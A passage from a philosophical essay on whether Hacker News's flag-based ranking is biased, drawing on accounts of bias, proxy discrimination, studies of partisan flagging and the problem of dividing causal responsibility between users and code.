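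Johnson applies the same idea to an applicant named Mary, whom three universities reject for mathematics. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at logic. The second believes in equality but has a vague sense that Mary is unsuitable. The third is a program that compares applicants with past students who succeeded, most of them men. In all three cases, the fact that Mary is a woman leads to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, so Johnson counts all three as having the same bias, although only the first evaluator would state it openly. Her definition doesn't require intention or a biased person, and the example of the shaded circle shows that it doesn't require unfairness either.

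Flags fit this account fairly well. A flag doesn't show whether a story broke the rules or merely annoyed someone, and the software lowers the story in either case. The rule about comments and votes is similar. More comments than votes may indicate anger or interest, but the rule treats them as a sign of anger. One commenter in the 2014 thread, who had posted twice and voted for the article once, asked whether that made the article worse than one he had voted for and never discussed. For Johnson, the assumption of anger could be a bias and still be a good one, and another commenter thought the rule worked pretty well.

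In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly replies that many standard cases of bias do not depend on gaps in the evidence. A referee who clearly sees the home team commit a foul but penalises the visitors is biased. A moderator who buried a story despite knowing that it followed the guidelines would be a similar case. Johnson's account is most convincing where software has to infer from limited evidence, such as a count of flags.

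None of these definitions requires intention, so dang could not rule out bias on the site just by showing that nobody had meant to disadvantage social issues. His better defence was that the rankings met the right standard.

### Four standards for a flag-driven site

Someone could judge a site whose rankings depend on user flags by at least four standards. The first is whether stories with equal votes and equal age get equal rank. The second is whether the rankings follow the site's own guidelines. The third is whether they match what readers would want after thinking it over. The fourth is whether stories get prominence in proportion to their public importance.

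In a hypothetical month, users submit 40 stories about discrimination at technology companies and 40 about programming tools, with the same votes and ages in both groups. Flags sink 30 of the discrimination stories and 10 of the programming stories. Under each standard, some of the 80 stories should have stayed up, and the useful figure is how many of those sank. The counts in the table are invented but consistent with one another and with a single set of rankings.

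| Standard | Discrimination stories that sank, out of those that should have stayed up | Programming stories that sank, out of those that should have stayed up | Biased against discrimination stories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rank for equal votes | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | Yes |
| The site's guidelines | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | No |
| What readers would want on reflection | 2 of 12 (17%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | No, but the ranking makes mistakes |
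| Public importance | 24 of 32 (75%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | Yes |

In this example, every story that sank had either started a fight or repeated old news, so the ranking was not at fault under the guidelines. Readers would have brought back eight of those stories, but the ranking wrongly sank the same share of each group, so its errors did not favor either group.

Equal rank for equal votes is close to the standard Garrett tested, and anyone can check it from public numbers. But it counts only readers' approval, so any flag that affected a story's rank would violate it. It also assumes that all votes deserve equal weight. In the thread, dang described good voting as voting for something you personally find intellectually interesting, regardless of who posted it or what your friends hope to promote. If he was right, two stories with 100 votes each may not deserve the same rank, because one may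 owe its votes to a publicity campaign.

The guidelines are the standard that dang relied on. They give moderators a reason to overrule people who flag out of dislike, and they let users predict what will sink. But comparing rankings with the guidelines cannot reveal a slant in the guidelines themselves. If a site's rules excluded every story written by a woman, its rankings could follow the rules perfectly and still be grossly unfair. This is a good reason to insist, as Kelly does, on genuine norms, which a website can't create just by publishing a rule.

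Stinson explains that specialists in recommendation software call a recommender biased when its suggestions differ systematically from what its users truly prefer, a standard close to readers' considered preferences. What users do on a site can be a poor guide to what they prefer. YouTube optimised its recommendations for watch time and clicks, which probably seemed a fair substitute for satisfaction until people blamed the recommendations for spreading extreme videos. On Hacker News, the regular user who flagged diversity stories admitted that he also willingly joined the fights beneath them. His comments suggested that he wanted those discussions, but on reflection he stood by his flagging.

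It is less clear which readers to ask. dang argued that angry threads drive thoughtful users away and attract people who enjoy a fight. A critic replied that burying controversial stories also drives thoughtful users away, especially those who want to read criticism of Silicon Valley. If both were right, either policy would gradually leave the site with readers who approved of it. Current users would then tend to favour the site's existing policy when surveyed.

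That critic preferred public importance as the standard. He considered women in startups a far more important topic than another round of funding for Uber, and thought the moderators had a duty to keep stories about it visible. Another commenter doubted that visibility on Hacker News would achieve much. A more basic problem is that, by this standard, almost any specialist site ranks nearly everything wrongly, since a programming tutorial matters less to the public than a war or an election. Public importance suits a general newspaper, but applying it to a technology site requires a further argument. Garrett had part of one, because the harassment he wanted people to read about was happening in the readers' own industry.

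No ranking can satisfy all four standards when they conflict. Danks and London make the same point about self-driving cars. Some people think a car should minimise deaths wherever they occur, while others think it may give extra weight to its passengers, so somebody will consider the car biased whatever the manufacturer chooses.

### Whether declared editorial selection is a bias

dang's concession was really a defence of the guidelines, since he thought that dropping the bias against angry discussions would ruin the site. Every publication selects, of course. Hacker News differs from a magazine mainly in leaving much of the selecting to its readers.

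One can argue that such selection is not a bias. People don't call a chess magazine biased for leaving out football. The review of *Bias* makes the related point that fairness requires similar treatment only for cases that are similar in relevant ways. A basketball team isn't biased for hiring the better players. If Hacker News exists for thoughtful conversation, the likelihood of an angry argument is a relevant difference between two stories, and the site can act on it without being biased.

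Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against the idea that "bias" has a neutral sense. If Berker is right, dang should not have called the guidelines biased while defending them. Kelly thinks some neutral uses of the word are proper. Ordinary usage seems to support Kelly, since people talk about biased coins without complaining, although it's harder to hear "the site is biased" as a neutral remark.

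The opposite view is that a preference is still a bias when it is disclosed. A story that sinks under a published policy loses as many readers as one that sinks under a secret policy. The critic in the thread added that "not saying something sometimes sends as clear a message as saying it". On Danks and London's definition, the policy is plainly a bias relative to votes, but a bias in this sense isn't necessarily bad. Antony (2022) argues that even partiality toward particular people can be good, because babies, and probably adults too, need sustained attention from specific people to flourish.

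Declared selection is biased relative to the standards it sets aside, and the purpose it serves may justify that bias. With the declaration, users know what to expect and critics have something definite to test, but it does not prove that the purpose is good or that the site pursues it evenly.

Critics in the thread challenged Hacker News on both counts. One suggested that if the aim was to avoid angry discussions, the site could close the comments on sensitive stories and leave the stories on the front page. This was a clever proposal because it addressed the discussion, which dang objected to, without lowering stories on a subject he said he didn't object to. Another commenter answered that popular stories are often bad and that readers need somewhere to rebut them. Somebody suggested that people could write rebuttals on their own blogs, but these would arrive hours or days later, after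 most readers had seen the original. That is a fair reason to keep the comments open, but it also means that the site lowers some stories that may be worth reading in order to prevent a bad discussion.

The critic also complained about inconsistency. He accepted that technical discussions often educate people, but asked what anyone gained from discussing startups that had raised money or the celebrities of Silicon Valley. "It's just people schmoozing for entertainment," he wrote. If those threads are as empty as the ones about diversity, and users flag only the diversity threads, the site is biased by the standard dang himself proposed. Dang could answer that angry threads drive people away and empty but friendly ones do not. But then the site would really be favoring calm over conflict, rather than good discussion in general, and would have to defend that preference in its guidelines.

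## Can rules that never look at a story's subject be biased?

One can set out dang's defence of the Hacker News ranking as a short argument:

1. The code reads votes, flags and time, not what a story is about.
2. A rule is biased against a subject only if it takes that subject into account.
3. So the code is not biased against any subject, and the differences between subjects come from the users.

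The first premise describes a content-blind rule, meaning one that doesn't take an item's subject as input. If both premises hold, the code is not biased. The rest of the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because moderators also change rankings by hand and somebody decided that flags would lower a story's rank.

### Algorithms as mathematics

Some computer scientists think no algorithm can be biased, whatever it reads, because algorithms are mathematics. Pedro Domingos argued this in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), where he compared learning algorithms to the formula y = ax + b. He thought rational people should celebrate if algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias" took over decisions from humans. But he granted that data and data scientists can have biases, and that algorithms coded by humans "can in principle do whatever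 we tell them". Hacker News's programmers wrote its ranking rules by hand, so those rules could be biased even if Domingos is right.

Bridewell and colleagues answered the general claim with a syllogism. If people are algorithms, and algorithms cannot be biased, then people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Many AI researchers believe the first premise, and Domingos himself had argued that the human brain runs a single master algorithm for learning. Anyone who holds both premises has to give one up or qualify it.

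This argument works against Domingos, but a defender of Hacker News can avoid it by denying that people are algorithms. Bridewell and colleagues discuss that reply, including the view that a mind is an algorithm plus a history of experience. They also offer a revised syllogism, in which people are general learning algorithms and such algorithms have no societal bias before they meet any data. They aren't sure that people start without such bias, since people may be born with a tendency to sort others into groups. If the syllogism is right, it shows only that a learning program has no societal bias before someone trains it.

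Domingos's formula, ax + b, is also a poor example of neutrality. In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) replied that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. If x is a test score that is five points too low for one group, the result will be 5a too low for that group. Gelman thought Domingos was half right, since a number can favour a group in one setting and disadvantage it in another, and trying to correct for bias can make things worse.

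A straight line can fit badly even when the data are perfect. Bridewell and colleagues point out that if the true relationship is a curve such as y = x², no amount of data will make y = ax + b fit it. For values of x between 0 and 1, the best straight line gives results that are too low at both ends and too high in the middle. If one group of people is mostly at the ends, the errors will mostly disadvantage them.

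Stinson describes a similar problem in k-means, a standard method that divides data points into k clusters by minimising their total distance from the clusters' centres. Suppose a planner uses it to place two clinics. A town of 1,000 people stretches evenly along ten kilometres of road, and ten more people live in a village ten kilometres beyond the end of it. With one clinic in the middle of the town and one in the village, the residents' distances to their nearest clinic add up to 2,500 kilometres. With both in the town, the total falls to about 1,375, so the method puts both there. The villagers then live about 12.5 kilometres from a clinic, while nobody in the town lives much more than 2.5 kilometres from one. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody has to choose what the method minimises, and researchers have written a fairer version of k-means by changing that quantity.

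### Did the code ignore subjects?

By dang's own account, the first premise was not strictly true, because the software had special cases for stories about the NSA and ebola. He could fairly say that these rules were temporary and that neither concerned diversity or harassment. But they show that the programmers could single out a subject when they wanted to, so the lack of a rule about social issues was their choice and not a limit of the software.

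A rule can take a subject into account through a stand-in, as the NSA rule did. As far as Ken Shirriff could tell, the software looked for those three letters in the title. It would have missed an article about the agency's surveillance if the title didn't include them, and it would have lowered an article about another body with the same initials. The programmers presumably chose the letters because they usually go along with the subject. dang sensibly listed the rule as an exception, even though it never checked what a story was about.

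The code used more than votes, flags and time. The version of the scoring formula in *How Hacker News ranking really works* multiplied the score of a post without a link by 0.4, that of a "lightweight" story by 0.17 and that of a joke by 0.1. These factors depend on the kind of post, but not on whether it covers social issues. The penalties on particular websites are closer to a subject penalty, since a newspaper covers politics more often than a code-sharing site does. But Shirriff's list of penalized sites included both theguardian.com and github.com, so it has no obvious political slant. He mentions a harmless explanation for these penalties: several people often submit the same story from a popular source at once, which gives it more votes than it deserves.

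The rule for overheated discussions is strictly content-blind because it only compares the number of comments with the number of votes. But stories on a subject that people would rather argue about than vote for will trigger it more often. One reader of Shirriff's article reported that the rule had penalised their honest, uncontroversial posts on gender, and added, "Apparently it was too much discussion." People aren't the best judges of whether their own posts are uncontroversial, and a single report can't show how often this happens, but it does describe how a content-blind rule could put a subject at a disadvantage.

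Lobsters, another discussion site about computing, has a rule that explicitly depends on a story's topic. Raykar (2026) explains in *How the Lobsters front page works* that each story has tags, and some, such as "culture" and "rant", lower its starting score. The rest of the score is the base-10 logarithm of the story's points, plus a term that is one unit higher for every 22 hours later the story is submitted. Hypothetically, a tag that took off half a unit would have the same effect as submitting the story 11 hours earlier, and the story would need about three times as many points to make up for it. Votes on the comments normally help a story, but they don't count if its starting score is negative.

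If the second premise is right, Lobsters' code is biased against culture and Hacker News's is not, even if stories about culture do much worse on Hacker News. That distinction would matter to somebody auditing the code, but it wouldn't help the people who write the stories.

### Rules that read a stand-in

A proxy is a feature that a rule reads and that correlates with one it does not read. In cities where neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines, a postal code can be a proxy for ethnicity. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal gender. It therefore rejects "fairness through unawareness", the policy of withholding a protected characteristic from a program. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which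 are sets of features that reveal the characteristic only in combination.

The Toronto school boards' alphabetical order is a cleaner test of the second premise than anything on Hacker News, because nobody voted on or flagged anything. The rule used only surnames, but most of the children it delayed were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people.

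With those frequencies, a rule that delays X, Y and Z is about nine times as likely to delay an Asian child as a white one. It still delays fewer than 7 per cent of Asian children, so being Asian is a poor predictor of delay. A delay is a much stronger sign that a child is Asian, since in an imaginary district with one Asian child for every four white ones, about 69 per cent of the delayed children would be Asian.

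The shortage of teachers doesn't explain why these particular children had to wait, even though a defender of alphabetical order could argue that nobody would have waited if there had been enough teachers. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had argued in another case that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that better data would fix the problem. Stinson notes that fixing the data here would mean forcing new surnames on people.

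The boards could have drawn lots instead. A lottery also ignores ancestry and would have delayed just as many children, but those children probably wouldn't have been mostly Chinese-Canadian. So the choice between two rules that ignore ancestry can still affect who bears the loss. If we accept the second premise, we have to say that the alphabetical rule wasn't biased, and we then need another word for what was wrong with using it.

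A rule can also put a kind of item at a disadvantage without using any proxy for a human group. Collaborative filtering, a common recommendation method, suggests items that similar users liked and ignores the items' content. Stinson explains that it therefore can't recommend items nobody has rated yet, and recommends very popular items too much. Specialists routinely call both effects biases, in the statistical sense.

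So the second premise is false if "takes into account" means "reads directly". But it would also be a mistake to call every correlated feature a proxy and every proxy a bias. Domingos objected that banning all variables correlated with race or gender would make machine learning essentially impossible. Tschantz, who is much more worried about proxies, also warns in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that an auditor could "go proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature. He breaks proxy discrimination into several elements and thinks the case for using the term is stronger when more of them are present. The table applies five of them to three rules.

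| Element | "NSA" in a title | Alphabetical order in Toronto | Flags on Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: what the rule may disadvantage | Stories about the agency | Chinese-Canadian children | Stories on social issues |
| Capacity: does the feature go along with the target? | Closely | Yes, for surnames in Z | Partly, since users flag much else too |
| Use: does the feature affect the result? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
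| Target unused: does the rule avoid reading the target itself? | Strictly, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact: does the target do worse? | Yes | Yes | Probably, when the stories are controversial |
| Capacity-induced use: is the feature in use because it goes along with the target? | Yes | No | Not according to dang |

The last row separates the NSA rule from the other two. Some legal scholars would reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like the NSA rule, in which a feature is useful because of its link to the protected characteristic. Discrimination law can also cover the other cases. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that direct discrimination under European law means treating people worse on grounds of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts some people at a particular disadvantage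 without adequate justification.

In effect, the second premise recognises only the direct kind, and it draws even that too narrowly. In the Dekker case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was discrimination on grounds of sex, because the two are inseparable. The letters "NSA" in a title are almost as closely tied to the agency. Flags are much more loosely tied to social issues, so the flag rule is more like a candidate for the indirect kind. (These laws protect people and not topics, so the comparison is only an analogy.)

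### Decisions about flags

The same users, with the same opinions, would produce a different front page under different rules for flagging. When dang attributed differences between topics to "the inputs users give it", he left out the decisions that determine what effect those inputs have.

One decision is who may flag, and Hacker News reserves the flag link for users with enough karma. In 2014, Altman wrote that people sometimes asked him how users from historically marginalised groups could shape the site when downvoting required so much karma. He called this a fair question and said that the site was experimenting with a lower threshold for downvotes and that nearly everyone could already flag. In answering this way, he accepted that a threshold can affect some groups' influence more than others', even if the rule mentions no group.

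The effort a flag takes also matters. A user can flag a story with the link under its title, but has to open a comment's own page before flagging it. In 2016, dang called this extra step a speed bump to discourage impulsive flagging. Stories have no such step, so a headline that annoys people at first glance is more exposed to flags than an annoying comment.

Sites also decide what a flag does. According to the community site MetaFilter, its flags go into a queue that moderators read. If Hacker News's flags did only that, they wouldn't sink a story until a moderator agreed. According to Discourse, its forum software automatically hides a post once the post's flag score passes a threshold that the site can set, and by default one spam flag from a highly trusted user is enough to hide a new user's post. Hacker News has lowered the number of flags needed to kill a comment at least once.

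Users who disagree with a flag on Hacker News cannot directly cancel it. They can vote for the story, but they can vouch for it only once it is dead. Moderators can cancel flags at any time, and they consider the story's subject when they do. In February 2025, the moderator dang agreed that users were heavily flagging discussions of Elon Musk, but said moderators had turned off the flags on quite a few of them. Musk was still by far the most discussed topic on the site. According to the Hacker News FAQ, moderators also intervene less when a story concerns Y Combinator or one of its startups.

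Finally, moderators decide who loses the right to flag. In December 2025, dang wrote that they usually take it away from accounts that flag only political stories, and always from the same political position. Someone who flags political stories on every side can keep it. This policy sensibly stops one party from burying the other's news, but users can still flag politics as a whole off the front page. Even if the code ignores a story's subject, moderators who consider it have helped decide whose flags count.

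The moderators want those flags. In the same comment, dang compared the site to a toy shop, whose owners can agree that food is more important than toys without having to stock it. That may be a good policy for Hacker News, but it changes the last row of the table, because the moderators value the flag rule partly for its effect on one subject, politics. dang wrote this eleven years after the dispute with Garrett, so it doesn't prove what anyone intended in 2014. But it does mean the moderators can't now describe the scarcity of political stories as something users happen to cause.

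### Software and downvotes

dang's best reply in 2014 was that, by his critic's logic, software must also be biased against whatever users downvote. Any site that sorts by votes has to put something at the bottom, and nobody thinks that software for counting ballots is biased against the candidate who loses.

The critic had written that the algorithm was "penalizing" stories on social issues, but dang answered a slightly different charge, that it was biased. A rule penalises a subject if it puts that subject at a disadvantage, as voting software does to whatever users vote down. Bias also requires a departure from some standard. A ballot count meets the obvious standard, because the voters answer the same question that the count is meant to settle, and a vote for one candidate counts as much as a vote for another.

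Flags are less like ballots than dang's comparison suggests. Not all flaggers are answering the moderators' question of whether a story belongs on the site, and readers who think it does have no equal and opposite flag to use. A determined minority can therefore sink a story that most readers would have kept, which couldn't happen in a fair two-way vote. Hacker News's moderators turn off unfair flags, so they don't accept that every story users flag should sink.

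The site has treated even the software's response to downvotes as its own decision. In 2014 it briefly tried a rule that killed comments once they had enough downvotes. Altman reported that many users objected because the software already faded such comments, and they thought killing them was too harsh a punishment for unpopular opinions. The site reversed the change. The rule didn't consider a comment's content, and users were free to downvote whatever they liked, but the objectors still thought it treated unpopular opinions unfairly. They didn't object to the software lowering or fading those comments, only to killing them.

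The legal idea of indirect discrimination suggests a way to distinguish an algorithm that is biased from one that is responding to users. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition software makes more errors for some groups. The company might defend the software as the only feasible way to keep passengers safe, but the defence would succeed only if the disadvantage to those groups was proportionate to that aim. Similarly, software that ranks posts lower when users vote them down puts some subjects at a disadvantage, but this is easy to justify because readers voted in order to sort the posts.

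Lowering stories that users flag needs a longer justification. dang's is that angry threads drive thoughtful people away. That justifies acting on flags on stories that have started a fight or are likely to, but not on flags from people who simply don't want others to read about a subject. The code gives both kinds of flag the same effect, so how well the justification works depends on why people flag.

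## Do unequal flags show biased flaggers?

Users may flag one subject more than another because more of the stories about it break the rules, or because users are quicker to flag it. A count of flags is consistent with both explanations. A site's critics tend to assume that users are quicker to flag the subject, while its defenders tend to assume that more of the stories break the rules.

### Three explanations for one flag rate

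A subject's flag rate is the share of its stories that users flag. It is the sum of correct flags, on stories that break the rules, and mistaken flags, on innocent ones:

flag rate = (share of stories that break the rules × chance that users flag a violation) + (share that keep the rules × chance that users flag an innocent story)

Suppose 5 per cent of stories about programming tools break the rules, and users flag half of those violations and 2 per cent of the innocent stories. Users then flag 2.5 + 1.9 = 4.4 per cent of all programming stories. They flag 6.8 per cent of stories about discrimination at technology companies. If 10 per cent of the discrimination stories break the rules, and users treat them exactly as they treat programming stories, the rate is 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 per cent. But the rate is the same if only 5 per cent break the rules and users still flag half of those, but flag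 about 4.5 per cent of the innocent ones, more than twice the rate for innocent programming stories.

A third possibility is that users might flag 98 per cent of the violations among discrimination stories but only half of those among programming stories, while making mistakes at the same 2 per cent rate on both. The extra flags on discrimination stories would all be correct, but users would be enforcing the rules more strictly on that subject, like police who stop speeding drivers only if their cars are red.

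| Per 1,000 stories | Programming | Discrimination, if more stories break the rules | Discrimination, if users make more mistakes | Discrimination, if users are stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that break the rules | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Stories that users flag | 44 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Innocent stories among those flagged | 19 (43%) | 18 (26%) | 43 (63%) | 19 (28%) |
| Violations that users miss | 25 | 50 | 25 | 1 |

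Reading all 68 flagged stories would show whether users were making more mistakes, because 43 of the stories would be innocent if they were. Under the other two explanations, 18 or 19 would be innocent, which is too small a difference to tell those explanations apart. That requires also reading some of the 932 stories that nobody flagged. A random 200 of them would contain about 11 violations if discrimination stories broke the rules more often, and probably none if users were stricter.

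Comparing only the shares of innocent stories would be a mistake. Even-handed users produce a share of 43 per cent for programming and 26 per cent for discrimination, only because there are more violations among the discrimination stories. Someone could misread the lower share as leniency towards discrimination stories.

All of this assumes the people who check the stories are fair. If they share the flaggers' opinions, they will tend to confirm the flags.

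A study of Twitter suspensions dealt with that problem by using two sets of judges to rate news sites. In *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) and four co-authors sampled 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Joe Biden and half for Donald Trump. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 4.5 per cent of the Biden group and 19.6 per cent of the Trump group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites.

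A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions in the Trump group. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found a gap in the same direction on X's Community Notes, where users with differing views have to agree that a post is misleading. Neither result shows that the platform was neutral. The similar ratios do not prove that Twitter suspended people because of the links they had shared, and Mosleh and his co-authors accept that it could also have been biased. They argue that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias until one knows how the groups behaved.

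### Experiments with the same words and a different target

Experimenters who write the posts themselves don't have to ask whether one subject attracts worse posts. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) reports five experiments conducted in 2023 with nearly 1,600 Americans. Participants read 48 made-up comments below a news story and flagged any they found offensive and would normally report. Half the comments were abusive and half were mild criticism, such as the complaint that a party's supporters are boring. In the first experiment, some participants read comments about Democrats and others read nearly identical comments about Republicans. Later experiments used opposing sides on vaccination, climate change and abortion.

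Participants mostly flagged abuse, whoever its target was, but they flagged it more often when it was aimed at their own side. In the first experiment, participants flagged 50.5 per cent of the abuse aimed at their own party and 43.8 per cent of the abuse aimed at the other. The gap was widest in an experiment on abortion, where the figures were 65.4 and 53.7 per cent. According to the paper's abstract, participants were between 17 and 63 per cent more likely to flag abuse of their own side, but those figures compare odds. The rates themselves were between 7 and 22 per cent higher.

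In the first experiment, only Republicans showed the bias. Democrats flagged about 46 per cent of the abuse aimed at each party. But the other experiments showed no consistent difference between left and right, and the researchers could not explain the Democrats' result. They had not measured how strongly people identified with their side, and the news stories may have slightly favoured one side.

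A small bias in mistaken flags can matter more than a larger bias in correct ones, because most comments on a real site are not abusive. Participants in the abortion experiment rarely flagged mild criticism, but they flagged 5 per cent of it when it was aimed at their own side and 1 per cent when it was aimed at the other. If 50 of every 1,000 comments about each side were abusive and the rest were mild criticism, the experiment's flagging rates would produce about 80 flags on comments about the flaggers' own side and 36 on comments about the other. About 38 of the 44 extra flags would be on mild criticism. This is a rough projection, since people may flag differently when abuse is rare and nobody is paying them to look for it.

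These experiments show that unequal flagging can come from the flaggers alone, since the posts differed only in whom they targeted. But the posts were insults and criticism of people, while a Hacker News flag on a story may be a complaint about the subject or the discussion.

### Do partisan flaggers make worse mistakes?

Which posts a site's users flag most depends on who sees what, as well as on any bias in individual flags. *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (Coscia and Rossi, 2020) starts with a puzzling finding from data on links that Italians had shared on Facebook. The ten websites whose links had most often gone to fact-checkers were national newspapers, established news sites and one satirical site. The newspaper la Repubblica led with 270 reports. The fact-checkers had rated the reported news from these sites as true, apart from the satire.

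To explain this, Coscia and Rossi simulated about 16,000 users and a set of news sources. Each had a political position between −1 and 1, with most near the middle. The more extreme a source was, the less truthful they made it. Users mostly followed sources and befriended people with positions like their own. When a user saw a news item, the program calculated how unacceptable it was to them. The published formula simplifies to:

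unacceptability = political distance / (political distance + truthfulness)

Users flagged an item if this number was above one threshold, and passed it on to their friends if it was below another. Suppose the threshold for flagging is 0.3, and a user at position 0.6 sees a perfectly truthful item from a source at 0. The number is 0.6 / 1.6, or about 0.38, so the user flags the item. For an item from a source at the user's own position, the number is zero even if the item's truthfulness is only 0.4, so the user passes it on.

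In the simulation, users mostly flagged neutral and truthful sources. These sources were the most common, and their items spread from friend to friend until some reached users far from the political centre, who flagged them. Slanted items stayed among users who agreed with them and had no reason to flag them. When Coscia and Rossi let users form friendships regardless of politics, flags became better at identifying false news. When users judged items only on truthfulness, they mainly flagged the least truthful ones, but this version matched the Facebook data much less closely.

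The simulation shows that partisan flagging could produce the Italian pattern, but not that it did. Coscia and Rossi built in both the link between extremity and falsehood and the users' habit of flagging what they disagreed with. The main result also held only when users were fairly quick to flag, although those settings best fitted the data. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Unlike the flag rate, which is a share, the Italian figures are counts, so a newspaper that publishes more articles to more readers will collect more flags even if each reader is no more likely to flag it.

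In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues tested how partisans flag headlines. In late 2022 they showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that were false or misleading. Twenty headlines were about entertainment. The other 60 were split evenly between true and false, and between favouring Democrats and favouring Republicans. Participants had to write a reason for every flag, and 31 per cent flagged nothing.

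The researchers split participants in half by political motivation, a score that combined dislike of the other party, strong positions on issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half were more biased, in that a larger share of their flags went to headlines that favoured the other party. But they were also more accurate, with 77 per cent of their 10,259 flags on false headlines, compared with 61.5 per cent of the less motivated half's 5,305. The results were similar when the researchers examined dislike and strong positions separately, which suggests that knowledge alone did not explain the accuracy.

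This fits the third explanation in the table better than the second. The motivated participants were especially strict about false headlines that helped the other party, and much less inclined to flag true ones. They made more mistakes in total, 2,363 compared with 2,040, because they flagged so much. Their accuracy might also be lower on a site like Hacker News, where flagging takes one click, nobody has to give a reason, and the question is whether a story belongs rather than whether it is true. There is more room for reasonable disagreement about whether a story will start a pointless fight than about whether a headline is false.

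### Splitting a gap between users and code

Even if we knew that flaggers were biased, we might not be able to say how much of a subject's lost visibility they caused. A flag reduces a story's visibility only if the code gives it some weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that the visibility a story loses equals its flags multiplied by a weight, and that a story about discrimination gets 10 flags while one about programming gets 4.

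| Flags on each story | Weight of a flag | Visibility lost by each | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 3 | 30 and 12 | 18 |
| 10 and 4 | 1 | 10 and 4 | 6 |
| 10 and 4 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 3 | 12 and 12 | 0 |

The gap of 18 disappears when users flag both stories equally, so a defender of the code could attribute all of it to the users. It also disappears when flags have no weight, so a critic could attribute all of it to the code. Both calculations are correct, but the two shares add up to 36, twice the actual gap.

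We could try changing one thing at a time. If we start with equal flags and a weight of 1, there is no gap. Making the flags unequal creates a gap of 6, and raising the weight to 3 then adds 12. If we raise the weight first, the gap stays at zero, and the unequal flags then add all 18. The users' share is therefore 6 or 18, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives the users 12 and the code 6. But if we start from a weight of zero, the same method gives the users and the code 9 each, and we can't tell from the site which starting point is right.

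In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why such attempts fail. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, which jointly determine traits such as height. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, took up the problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) and contrasted it with physics, where we can say how much each of two forces contributes to a body's acceleration.

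A site can have both causes that add and causes that multiply. If a moderator took another 5 points from the discrimination story, regardless of its flags, the gap would be 23 points and the moderator would clearly be responsible for 5 of them. The other 18 come from multiplying flags by a weight, so they can't be divided between the flags and the weight in the same way.

A common way around the problem is to ask what explains the differences between cases, instead of what produced any one case. Statisticians do this with the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among its apparent sources. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases are in the set. If everybody in a population has the same genes, their differences in height will come from the environment, no matter how much genes affect height. Northcott later extended this criticism, arguing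 that the technique is a poor measure of a cause's strength.

This may be why dang thought it obvious that users made the difference. All stories on Hacker News pass through the same code, so apart from special cases and moderators' decisions, stories on different subjects can fare differently only because users treat them differently. If we compared sites that had identical users but weighted flags differently, the code would explain all the differences. Garrett complained that the people in charge had built a system in which diversity stories could hardly stay visible. That complaint implies the second kind of comparison, between Hacker News and the site they could have built.

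A more useful test is to imagine replacing either the users or the code while keeping the other. The old penalty on titles containing "NSA" would have lowered such stories whoever used the site, so the code caused that effect. The gap of 18 would disappear with different users or with different code, so both are causes of it. The test shows which changes would close the gap, though not what share of it each cause is responsible for.

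A real swap is harder than the table suggests, because users change how they flag in response to the code. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) notes that some platforms hide heavily reported posts until a moderator can check them, which gives groups a reason to mass-report posts they dislike. If a lower weight also discouraged such a campaign, and the discrimination story got 6 flags instead of 10, the gap at a weight of 1 would be 2 instead of 6.

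The comments a site shows people can also change how they flag. In the abortion experiment by Enock and colleagues, each participant saw comments about only one side, and the gap in flagged abuse was about 12 percentage points. In a second version, other participants saw attacks on both sides in one feed, and the gap fell to about 4 points. The users in the two versions were similar, so the arrangement of the comments apparently affected their bias.

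### Groups that flag together

The flag-rate formula treats flags as independent decisions. Ten flags from people who have never met are better evidence about a story than ten from a group that agreed beforehand to sink it, but a program that only counts flags gives both the same weight.

In *User-generated censorship*, Peterson (2013) studied such a group on Digg, a social news site that had more than 30 million monthly visitors at its peak. The Digg Patriots were conservatives who coordinated their votes to make the site's front page more conservative. According to GEM Wiki's *Digg Patriots*, which cites a 2010 investigation by the progressive news site AlterNet, about 100 members buried 90 per cent of the non-conservative articles from certain websites within three hours.

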